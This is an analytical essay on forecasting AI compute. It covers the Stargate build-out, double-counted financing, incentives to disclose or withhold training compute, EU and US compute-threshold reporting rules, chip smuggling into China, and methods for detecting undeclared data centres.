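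A year after the Stargate announcement, the joint venture had no staff and was developing no data centres, according to a report by The Information summarised in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* (2026). The partners had argued over who was responsible for what, and lenders would not finance data centres that OpenAI built itself. OpenAI instead made separate agreements with Oracle and SoftBank, and construction continued under the Stargate name.

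In March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene data center site to about 2 gigawatts (TechRadar, *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*). Sources told Reuters that OpenAI would get the extra capacity at other sites (Tom's Hardware, *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*, 2026). Oracle said that two of Abilene's eight buildings were operating and that its agreement to supply OpenAI with 4.5 gigawatts was unaffected.

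Epoch AI tracks data center construction through satellite images, permits and company statements. In April, its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported that 0.3 gigawatts were operating at Abilene and that six other American sites were under construction. A *Changelog* (2026) entry shows that Epoch had just lowered its estimate for Abilene because a post by Oracle implied slower progress. The entry also moved the expected opening of the last two buildings from July to November.

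*OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that by 1 November the site had chips equivalent to about a million H100s and had cost $31.2 billion, or 6% of the promised $500 billion. Spending at the other sites would raise that share, but an even spread of $500 billion over four years would have meant more than $200 billion by then. The largest additions are still to come. Epoch AI projects that Stargate's New Mexico site will have about five times Abilene's current computing capacity in late 2028.

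Abilene's chips can draw 824 megawatts. With cooling and other equipment, the site could draw about 1.2 gigawatts, if the ratio Epoch AI used in April still holds. That is close to the site's planned size without the expansion. It is also about 12% of the 10 gigawatts OpenAI wanted across the project, or about 8% if only the chips are counted.

In April 2026, OpenAI said it had met its 10-gigawatt goal, years ahead of its 2029 target. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI counted capacity under contract, including 2 gigawatts from Amazon, which was not one of the original partners. OpenAI had earlier missed an internal goal of securing 10 gigawatts through SoftBank and Oracle alone by the end of 2025. Whether OpenAI was early or late therefore depends on which suppliers are included and whether capacity must be built to count.

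OpenAI's spending totals also covered different things. In early 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, which investors and chip manufacturers found hard to believe. The $500 billion Stargate project was announced a year later. The $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 was the closest of the three to actual compute use. The decline across these figures therefore does not mean that OpenAI's growth slowed.

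The capacity OpenAI used grew more steadily than its announcements suggest. It roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Tripling again would bring it to 5.7 gigawatts at the end of 2026, within the range of 5 to 6 that outside analysts forecast. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027 implies that growth will remain fast but slow slightly.

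Some announced investments get firm financing quickly. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch AI had traced nearly $50 billion of loans for the plan (*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, 2026). The lenders release much of this money only as equipment arrives, so even a fully financed project may have little working capacity at first.

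### Owned and used compute

A company's capital expenditure shows what it buys, but another company may use the equipment. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, so they count towards its capital expenditure, but OpenAI trains its models on them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use, so their own capital expenditure is small relative to it.

Capital expenditure can overstate how much compute a company devotes to frontier AI. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 but devoted about half of its capacity to its cloud business. It also ran systems unrelated to its leading models, such as content recommendation. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, but outside estimates suggest that about half of Meta's served recommendations and advertising in mid-2025. Epoch AI thinks that Meta's frontier laboratory probably had less compute than OpenAI,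 and that Google DeepMind may have had less too, even though Google and Meta rank far ahead of OpenAI in capital expenditure.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used an estimated 20–30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, probably equivalent to fewer than 4 million H100s. The exact share depends on how long new chips take to enter service. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data. They exclude the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Including those chips might add about five percentage points to the share.

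Compute can also move from one laboratory to another after the owner has paid for it. xAI built Colossus 1, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, to train its Grok models. In 2026 it rented the whole site, along with part of Colossus 2, to Anthropic. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that SpaceX's prospectus gives the price as $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. A forecaster who relied on xAI's past capital expenditure would credit Grok with compute that Anthropic now uses for Claude.

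Growth in capital spending can also be a poor guide to growth in a single developer's compute. The largest cloud companies increased their spending by about 70% a year, while OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. The gap arose partly because chips improved and partly because OpenAI took a growing share of the world's compute, which can't be inferred from any cloud company's total spending.

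### Counting the same dollar several times

Suppliers often finance the laboratories that buy from them. Amazon, for example, has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion, in stages of $5 billion, as capacity reaches agreed levels. Suppose Anthropic spends one stage on Amazon's cloud services, and Amazon spends $5 billion on the chips for those services. The same $5 billion appears as Amazon's investment in Anthropic, as part of Anthropic's purchase commitment and as Amazon's capital expenditure. Adding the three figures gives $15 billion, although Amazon bought only $5 billion of chips.

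Epoch AI traced loans to a company set up solely to buy Google's AI chips, which Broadcom produces, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Investors committed $34.5 billion to the company, and Anthropic's rent repays the loans with interest. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers part of the lenders' loss, up to a reported $29 billion.

Adding the loans, the equipment purchase and Anthropic's lease would give a total of more than $100 billion for about $35 billion of equipment. Including Broadcom's guarantee could add another $29 billion, although Broadcom pays only if Anthropic defaults. The data centres have separate lenders, owners and tenants, so a total could also count them several times.

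Anthropic can cover some lease payments by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes that convert into shares, instead of paying cash, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). Broadcom would then be supplier, guarantor and investor for the same equipment.

Double counting also exaggerates growth if these arrangements become more common. If chip purchases double in a year and each dollar is now counted twice instead of once, the published total quadruples. A forecaster can avoid this by counting each chip once, assigning it to its owner when estimating total supply and to its user when comparing laboratories.

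### The limit on future compute

Capital spending is most useful for estimating how much compute could exist one to three years ahead. A laboratory can't train a model in 2027 in a data centre that gets power in 2028, however much money it has. Forecasters therefore need the opening date of each phase, which companies often leave out of their announcements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives dates of March 2026 for the first phase of the Fairwater data centre and September 2027 for its completion.

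Such a limit can be calculated for Stargate's New Mexico site, which is projected to have the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s. A 100-day training run there at 30% utilisation would provide 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, about 20 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra under the same assumptions. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, however, it would increase more than 50-fold between Astra's training and early 2029. To stay on that trend, OpenAI would need a longer run, 8-bit arithmetic, higher utilisation or several sites working together.

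The limit is firmer for the whole industry than for one company, because a laboratory can rent capacity that someone else has already built, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. A laboratory can also assign more of its existing compute to training. Epoch AI estimated that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two years even if growth in total compute slowed.

Leading laboratories can expand by renting compute only while others have enough to rent. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and expand a third faster than the total. They would hold about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's, and total capital expenditure would become a much better guide to how much compute the leading laboratories can use.

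## Why published figures are overstated, understated or withheld

OpenAI met its 10-gigawatt goal early because it counted contracts as capacity, a definition that suits an announcement to investors. A company reporting the same capacity to a regulator might prefer a narrower definition. How a figure is likely to be wrong may therefore depend on who it is for. Investors and customers reward large plans, while regulators, export-control officials and rivals give a company reasons to report little or nothing. But a motive to misreport doesn't show that a company did so, and some figures that a developer had reason to distort have held up when outsiders checked them.

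### Who the figure is for

Announced plans are probably too high more often than too low, because investors want growth and customers want a supplier that won't run short of capacity. For example, a year after the $500 billion Stargate announcement, the joint venture had no staff. The announcement described an intention, and forecasters make an error if they treat it as spending.

Securities law makes exaggeration riskier because investors in the United States can sue over material misstatements in a prospectus. Errors in the amounts stated there should therefore be small, although the disclosure may be incomplete. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, gives its total compute bill but not the cost of any single model. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission also announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay $400,000 in penalties for false claims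 about their use of AI. Neither case concerned compute, and the commission brought both under the law on investment advisers, not the laws that cover a laboratory's prospectus.

Export controls give Chinese developers a reason to understate their hardware, since admitting to having restricted chips could expose them and their suppliers to American penalties. The chip-hours DeepSeek declared for V3 fit the model's size and training data, even though DeepSeek had this motive and a low figure also made it look efficient. The declared figure does not show how many chips DeepSeek owns.

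The best evidence of under-reporting to regulators comes from outside AI. French firms take on many extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found far more firms just below that size than just above it. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) attributed much of this excess to firms under-reporting their workforce rather than staying small. For AI, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, names under-reporting of compute as one of two main concerns about compliance. It describes a motive for under-reporting but cites no case of a developer doing so.

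Rivals can learn from an accurate figure what a result costs and whether it is worth copying. A company can prevent this by publishing nothing, so competition more often leads companies to withhold figures than to falsify them.

### When silence means a small figure

Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) showed that buyers will treat a company's silence about a fact as bad news if companies can disclose it at no cost and cannot lie about it. Companies then disclose one after another, starting with those that have the best news, a process known as unravelling.

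Suppose laboratories A, B and C have trained models with 12, 6 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and investors would value them at $12 billion, $6 billion and $3 billion if they knew these figures. Investors know the three values but not which laboratory has which. If all three stay silent, investors value each at the average, $7 billion. A can raise its valuation to $12 billion by disclosing its compute, so it does. The average of the other two is $4.5 billion, so B also discloses and is valued at $6 billion. Investors then know that the silent laboratory is C, which gains nothing by staying silent.

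Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure, such as the advantage rivals gain from the information. The table shows the result if this cost is the same for every laboratory.

| Cost of disclosing | Laboratories with a reason to disclose | Value of a silent laboratory to investors |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | $3 billion |
| $4 billion | A | $4.5 billion |
| $8 billion | None | $7 billion |

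In a simple example, companies A, B and C are worth $12 billion, $6 billion and $3 billion, but investors can't tell them apart unless they disclose their compute. If disclosing costs $4 billion, A discloses because it keeps $8 billion, more than the $7 billion average of the three. B would keep only $2 billion, less than the $3 billion investors would pay if they mistook it for C, so it stays silent. Investors then value B too low and C too high. If disclosing costs $8 billion, A would keep only $4 billion, less than the $4.5 billion it would get if investors assumed it was either B or C. All three therefore stay silent, including A, which has the most compute.

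In Verrecchia's model, a company discloses its news only if the news is above some cut-off, and the cut-off rises with the cost of disclosure. In practice, that cost may differ between companies. Rivals usually have the most to learn from the leader, so the leader may be the first to stop publishing.

Unravelling also requires buyers to be able to check a disclosure and to agree on whether a high or low figure is good news. Outsiders often can't check the training compute of a closed model. They also don't agree on which figure is better, because a large one suggests ambition and resources while a small one suggests efficiency, as it did for DeepSeek. The low disclosure scores of the largest developers are therefore not evidence that their training runs were small.

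### OpenAI's silence about GPT-4

In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count, number of training tokens and training compute (3.1 × 10^23 FLOP). Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 omitted all three, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time.

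The GPT-4 report included a chart relating training compute to the model's error in predicting text, with compute scaled so that GPT-4's equalled 1. The chart showed how well OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's error from runs with no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI withheld the figure that outsiders needed to convert the chart's values to FLOP and make similar forecasts themselves.

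The leaked hardware data imply about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 60 times GPT-3's compute. Anyone who took OpenAI's silence as a sign of a small training run would have greatly underestimated it. The case fits Verrecchia's model, in which a company with a large figure stays silent because rivals would benefit from disclosure. It can't confirm the model, because OpenAI also cited safety and nobody outside the company can tell how much each reason counted.

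### What the European Commission counts

Several laws now require developers to calculate their training compute, so figures exist that developers would not have volunteered. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

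The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what to include. The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but the guidelines list several exceptions:

| Counts towards the threshold | Need not be counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety tests |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples later discarded | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
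| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model from which this one is distilled |
| Anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Exploratory research, failed experiments, and training helper models such as those that score answers |

If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, for example, it must count the compute for all 100. The resulting total includes more than the final training run but much less than R&D compute, so a forecaster can't compare it directly with an estimate based on parameters and tokens. The difference could be about 25% for phi-4, which used an unusually large share of synthetic data.

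A developer must estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant figures and explaining how it was calculated. Developers may use either of the two standard methods, or another one, if they judge the result accurate to within 30%. A reported 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore correspond to anything from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25. That is precise enough for a forecaster, since compute grows by 30% in only two months at the recent rate.

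Forecasters outside the Commission do not normally see this figure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must give its AI Office documentation on compute and energy use on request, but the summary they must publish covers only training content. The European Commission's *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A model's presence on the list would show that it had passed the 10^25 threshold or that the Commission had designated it for other reasons, but not how far it exceeded the threshold.

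The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that changes to the Act in July 2026 postponed other duties but left those for general-purpose models in place.

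### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to notify the federal government at the same threshold, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but doesn't mention generating synthetic data. A model that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data would therefore count as 1.1 × 10^26 under the Commission's rules, but arguably only 9 × 10^25 under California's.

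California's SB 53 requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report when they release a new model, covering matters such as its intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law does not require any developer to publish the compute figure. A transparency report suggests only that the developer thinks the model exceeds 10^26 operations, and a cautious developer might publish one for a smaller model too.

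New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Neither duty covers the size of a training run.

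| Law | Compute threshold | What authorities receive | What the public can learn about compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The estimate in FLOP and the method | At most, that a model is on the systemic-risk list |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | That a developer treats a model as covered |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Incident reports | That a developer treats itself as covered |

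Legislators could also set the threshold in money. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, set a threshold of $100 million in training cost. As chips improve, a fixed sum buys more compute. If a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, a $100 million threshold allows more than twice as many FLOP after two years. Training cost also depends on what a developer pays for its chips, which makes it harder to check.

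### Counting narrowly

A threshold gives developers a reason to undercount only if their compute is just above it. The European threshold for systemic-risk models is 10^25 FLOP, so a developer that used 1.05 × 10^25 could avoid all the duties for such models by leaving out 5% of its compute. At 5 × 10^25, no plausible counting method would bring the figure below the threshold, and a developer that used 5 × 10^24 is already below it. Forecasters should therefore be most suspicious of figures just below a threshold. The lowest estimate for GPT-6 Astra in the earlier table, 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, is 26 times the European threshold, so this motive hardly affects estimates of the largest runs.

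A developer near the threshold has some legitimate choice about which compute estimate to report. Erben and colleagues note that the hardware and parameter methods can give results that differ by a factor of two. A developer might get 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP from one and 9 × 10^24 from the other, and report the lower result in good faith.

A developer can also choose a training method that uses less countable compute. Suppose it trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP for internal research, then distills it into a smaller one, using 1 × 10^24 FLOP to generate the training text and 8 × 10^24 to train the smaller model. Under the European Commission's exceptions, the smaller model counts as 9 × 10^24 FLOP, although its capabilities depend on almost 6 × 10^25. The Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk on other grounds. It might also treat the two as a single model, because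 its guidelines cover everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run.

Deliberate falsification would be harder to detect than a large mistake. Erben and colleagues recommend that the Commission require estimates by both methods and investigate gaps of more than tenfold. They acknowledge that this would not catch a developer whose false figures were consistent with each other. Cloud companies could confirm how much compute a customer used, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and a developer might own its chips or split the work among several suppliers.

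### Do models cluster below the threshold?

If developers avoided the threshold, there should be unusually many models just below 10^25 FLOP and unusually few just above it, just as unusually many French firms have 49 employees. No published study appears to have tested this. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) comes closest, but it forecasts how many models will pass each threshold and does not examine where models fall around it. It says the rules could make developers less willing to release models above the thresholds, but does not test whether this has happened.

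In April 2025, estimates put about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. These counts are weak evidence about whether developers avoid the European duties, because all of the models were released before those duties took effect that August.

A test with public data would also be weak. Even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates can be wrong by a factor of three. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP might appear in the database anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^25, so a real cluster of models below the threshold would spread across both sides of it. Developers' own figures would be more precise, but the developers might have adjusted them. The best test would compare developers' internal records of chip use with the totals they reported, which only a regulator could do.

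Finding no cluster in Epoch AI's data would therefore not show that developers count honestly. A cluster wouldn't prove misreporting either, because developers can legally stay below the threshold by training smaller models.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators should use compute thresholds, but only as an initial filter to decide which models deserve closer attention. They say capability tests and a risk assessment should then determine which safety measures the developer must take.

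Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds rests mainly on practical advantages. A developer can estimate training compute before it trains a model, whereas capability tests need a finished one. The calculation takes little work, and a cloud company can help to check it without seeing the model's design. Large training runs are expensive, so a threshold spares most small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler also consider compute hard to manipulate, because using less of it with the same methods produces a weaker model.

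Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in predicting text, fewer errors tend to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risks, but each link is imperfect. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were a poor proxy for risk and might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that this criticism matters less if passing the threshold leads only to closer examination.

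Using a compute threshold as a first filter works for models it catches by mistake, since tests can clear them later. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because it doesn't trigger tests for them. Better algorithms make such misses more likely. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a result that needed 10^25 FLOP in 2023 needs less than 4 × 10^23 three years later. The European rules partly address this by letting the Commission designate smaller models, although it would first have to learn what they can do.

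Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the ordinary cases they knew of. That reason is weaker now because reasoning models use a much larger share of their training compute for post-training. A 2025 study by Erben and three colleagues, including Heim, instead recommends counting all compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

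Developers can improve a model's answers after training has ended by using more inference compute, which even a careful count of training compute would leave out. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that none imposes a duty based on inference compute. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to build a highly capable model below a training threshold, including expanding an existing model and letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

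Regulators also have to decide how many models they can examine. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% confidence interval), and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but by Kumar and Manning's forecast, that threshold would soon cover more models than that. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run to date could keep the number steadier, with a median of 14 to 16 new models exceeding it each year.

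A threshold set relative to the largest training run would need a reliable figure for that run, so the leading developer's disclosure would have more influence over other developers' duties. If the leader understated its compute, the threshold would fall and cover more of its rivals' models, while overstating it would exempt some rivals. Erben and colleagues see a related risk in regular reviews of a fixed threshold, because developers could time their disclosures to influence where regulators set it.

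## Hidden compute and classified programmes

Reporting laws produce figures only for models that developers declare. Forecasters must also allow for capacity and projects that nobody declares, which can distort a forecast in different ways:

- Hidden compute is computing capacity that exists but appears in no public declaration. Missing it makes a country's or developer's total too low.
- Relabelled spending appears in a published budget under a heading that doesn't mention AI. The budget total may be right, but outsiders can't tell how much went to AI.
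- A classified programme is a state project whose existence, budget or results the law keeps secret. A forecaster who doesn't know about it leaves out a whole developer.

### Chips that reached China despite export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from simulations that varied the number of buyers and the size of their orders, using ranges based on real cases where possible. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year, though the share could range from 1% to 40%.

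Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two calculations to estimate that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One Epoch AI estimate of chip smuggling starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s went missing or left legitimate sales channels. Epoch AI discounts this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then divides the result by the share of smuggling it thinks has come to light, about 25%, and gets a median of 530,000 H100 equivalents. These figures imply that the discount reduces the alleged 282,000 to roughly 130,000.

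The other calculation multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, the ranges are 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips each, which gives 118,000 chips in total. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to about 144,000. Over both years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

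The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected. If that share were 10%, the 130,000 accepted chips would imply 1.3 million smuggled ones, and if it were 80%, only about 160,000. Epoch AI based its 25% figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). Nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at a similar rate.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same period. His estimate is well within Epoch AI's interval, but the agreement is weak confirmation because he started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI used the CNAS ranges for vendors and sales.

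In Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled compute tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of smuggled chips rose only from 169,000 to 280,000, because smugglers switched to more powerful chips. Counting chips alone would therefore miss much of the growth in compute.

### The court cases

Prosecutors in the United States and Singapore have brought several large cases. The chip numbers below come from Epoch AI:

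| Defendants | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of the server maker Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | US indictment, 2026 |
| Three men in Singapore | about 15,600 | about 15,600 | Fraud charges, 2025 |
| Hao Global, a Texas company | 1,776 | 1,776 | US guilty plea, 2025 |
| People linked to ALX Solutions, California | about 1,600 | about 1,600 | US charges, 2025 |
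| People linked to Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 | 126 | US charges, 2025 |

The Supermicro indictment alleges that $2.5 billion of servers went to a company that passed them on to China. It specifically alleges that $510 million of them arrived there in April and May 2025, and that most of the rest also went to China.

Half of the alleged smuggling total in Epoch AI's database comes from Supermicro and another 39% from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that is under investigation. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 reached China. If the courts or investigators clear both companies, little of the direct evidence for large-scale smuggling will remain.

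Trade statistics provide evidence that doesn't depend on the courts. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the ratio of compute to price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. However, two countries' records of the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

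C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used individual shipping records to trace 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian statistics.

### What the smuggled chips change in a forecast

If the central estimate is right, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute. A forecaster who counts only legal imports and domestic production would need to multiply that count by 1.5, a correction equal to about three months of growth if compute grows fivefold a year. At the top of Epoch AI's interval, the true total would be more than twice the forecaster's count, and the error would equal more than five months of growth.

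The national total doesn't show which developers have the chips. Vendors described selling 200 or 300 at a time, and the largest single orders in the press reports were for a few thousand. Hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips could therefore be spread across many small clusters, with no large secret one.

Construction plans don't show whether a company has the chips it plans to install. The Decoder reports that Bloomberg found plans for 39 data centres in western China that would use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, with about 70% of the planned capacity in one complex in Xinjiang. The plans did not include a source for the chips.

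These estimates also exclude chips outside China that Chinese companies use. Renting them through the cloud is generally legal. Companies have also bought chips through subsidiaries abroad, but it is unclear how many, according to FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses this compute unless it requires cloud companies to identify their customers.

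### Checks on an undeclared data centre

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined how well outsiders can find facilities of different sizes. The table combines its results with the training compute each facility could deliver in 100 days at 30% utilisation.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Training compute in 100 days | Model of similar size | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
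| 100 | 0.1 MW | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP | GPT-3 | None outside a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek-V3 | Cooling units like those on other buildings |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 | Unusually large cooling equipment |
| 100,000 | about 130 MW | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Less than half of GPT-6 Astra | Very large cooling and power equipment |

**Satellite images** can reveal hidden data centres because data centres need far more cooling than other buildings of their size. Chips equivalent to 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that only one public analysis supports the claim that satellites can reliably find facilities of this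 size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

A satellite image also can't show whose model runs at a site. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's warning that AI companies sometimes rent sites under secret agreements. Epoch AI's satellite project had located only about 15% of the world's AI chips, because it looked for the largest sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which relied on public records, estimates that its dataset covers 10–20% of existing systems.

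Electricity use gives a similar limit. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for an intelligence agency to examine individually. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, as do many ordinary businesses. Grid records also miss sites that generate their own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more than the 130 megawatts that 100,000 H100s need.

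Even the legitimate industry's energy use is hard to estimate. According to FlowingData's *Unknowable energy footprint*, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory concluded that companies and utilities disclose too little for reasonable projections of data centres' future energy demand.

**Sales records** cover more chips. A handful of companies make almost all advanced AI chips and the memory they need, so investigators can start from production figures. Public sources identify the owners of 15.7 million (78%) of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents produced. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million of the rest. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s running for 100 days could provide about four times the middle estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute.

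Errors in chip counts can also be large. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other" owners. The error had inflated the total by about a million H100-equivalents. Sales records also don't show whether an owner later assigns a declared chip to a secret project.

**Hiring and other human sources** can reveal what a building is for, which images and power records can't. Investigators can look for specialists who change jobs or stop publishing, and employees may talk. But small facilities employ few people, so these sources also become less useful as projects shrink.

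Splitting training across several sites weakens all the physical checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) says the growing success of such decentralised training makes inspection harder.

As algorithms improve, dangerous projects gradually become too small to detect. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a result that needs 100,000 H100s today will need about 11,000 in two years, close to the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden capacity is the part of an international agreement that would fail first as the compute needed falls. They can't rule out hidden clusters of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owners try to conceal them.

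### How much compute a state could hide

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has estimated how much compute could escape a verified agreement between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group concluded that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

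The 98.5% is a share of chips, not the probability of catching a particular hidden programme, and it assumes much more cooperation than exists now. The two governments would jointly control new chips, search manufacturers' customer records and send inspectors to each other's data centres. The project itself estimates that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval). That range assumes a competent American effort to prevent diversion and a Chinese effort that begins one year before the agreement. Public sources can now trace only 78% of chips to an owner, so reaching 98.5% depends on powers that no government has yet used for this purpose.

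The estimate of more than a decade assumes that progress depends mainly on compute and that few new algorithms leak to the secret project. Today 1.5% of the world's stock would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents. In 100 days they could provide 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the middle estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A project of that size could therefore train a model on the scale of today's best. Whether it would then fall behind depends on how much compute it needs for experiments and how much it can learn from others.

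Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives a similar figure in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise. He says about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare. This isn't independent support, because it comes from the same group.

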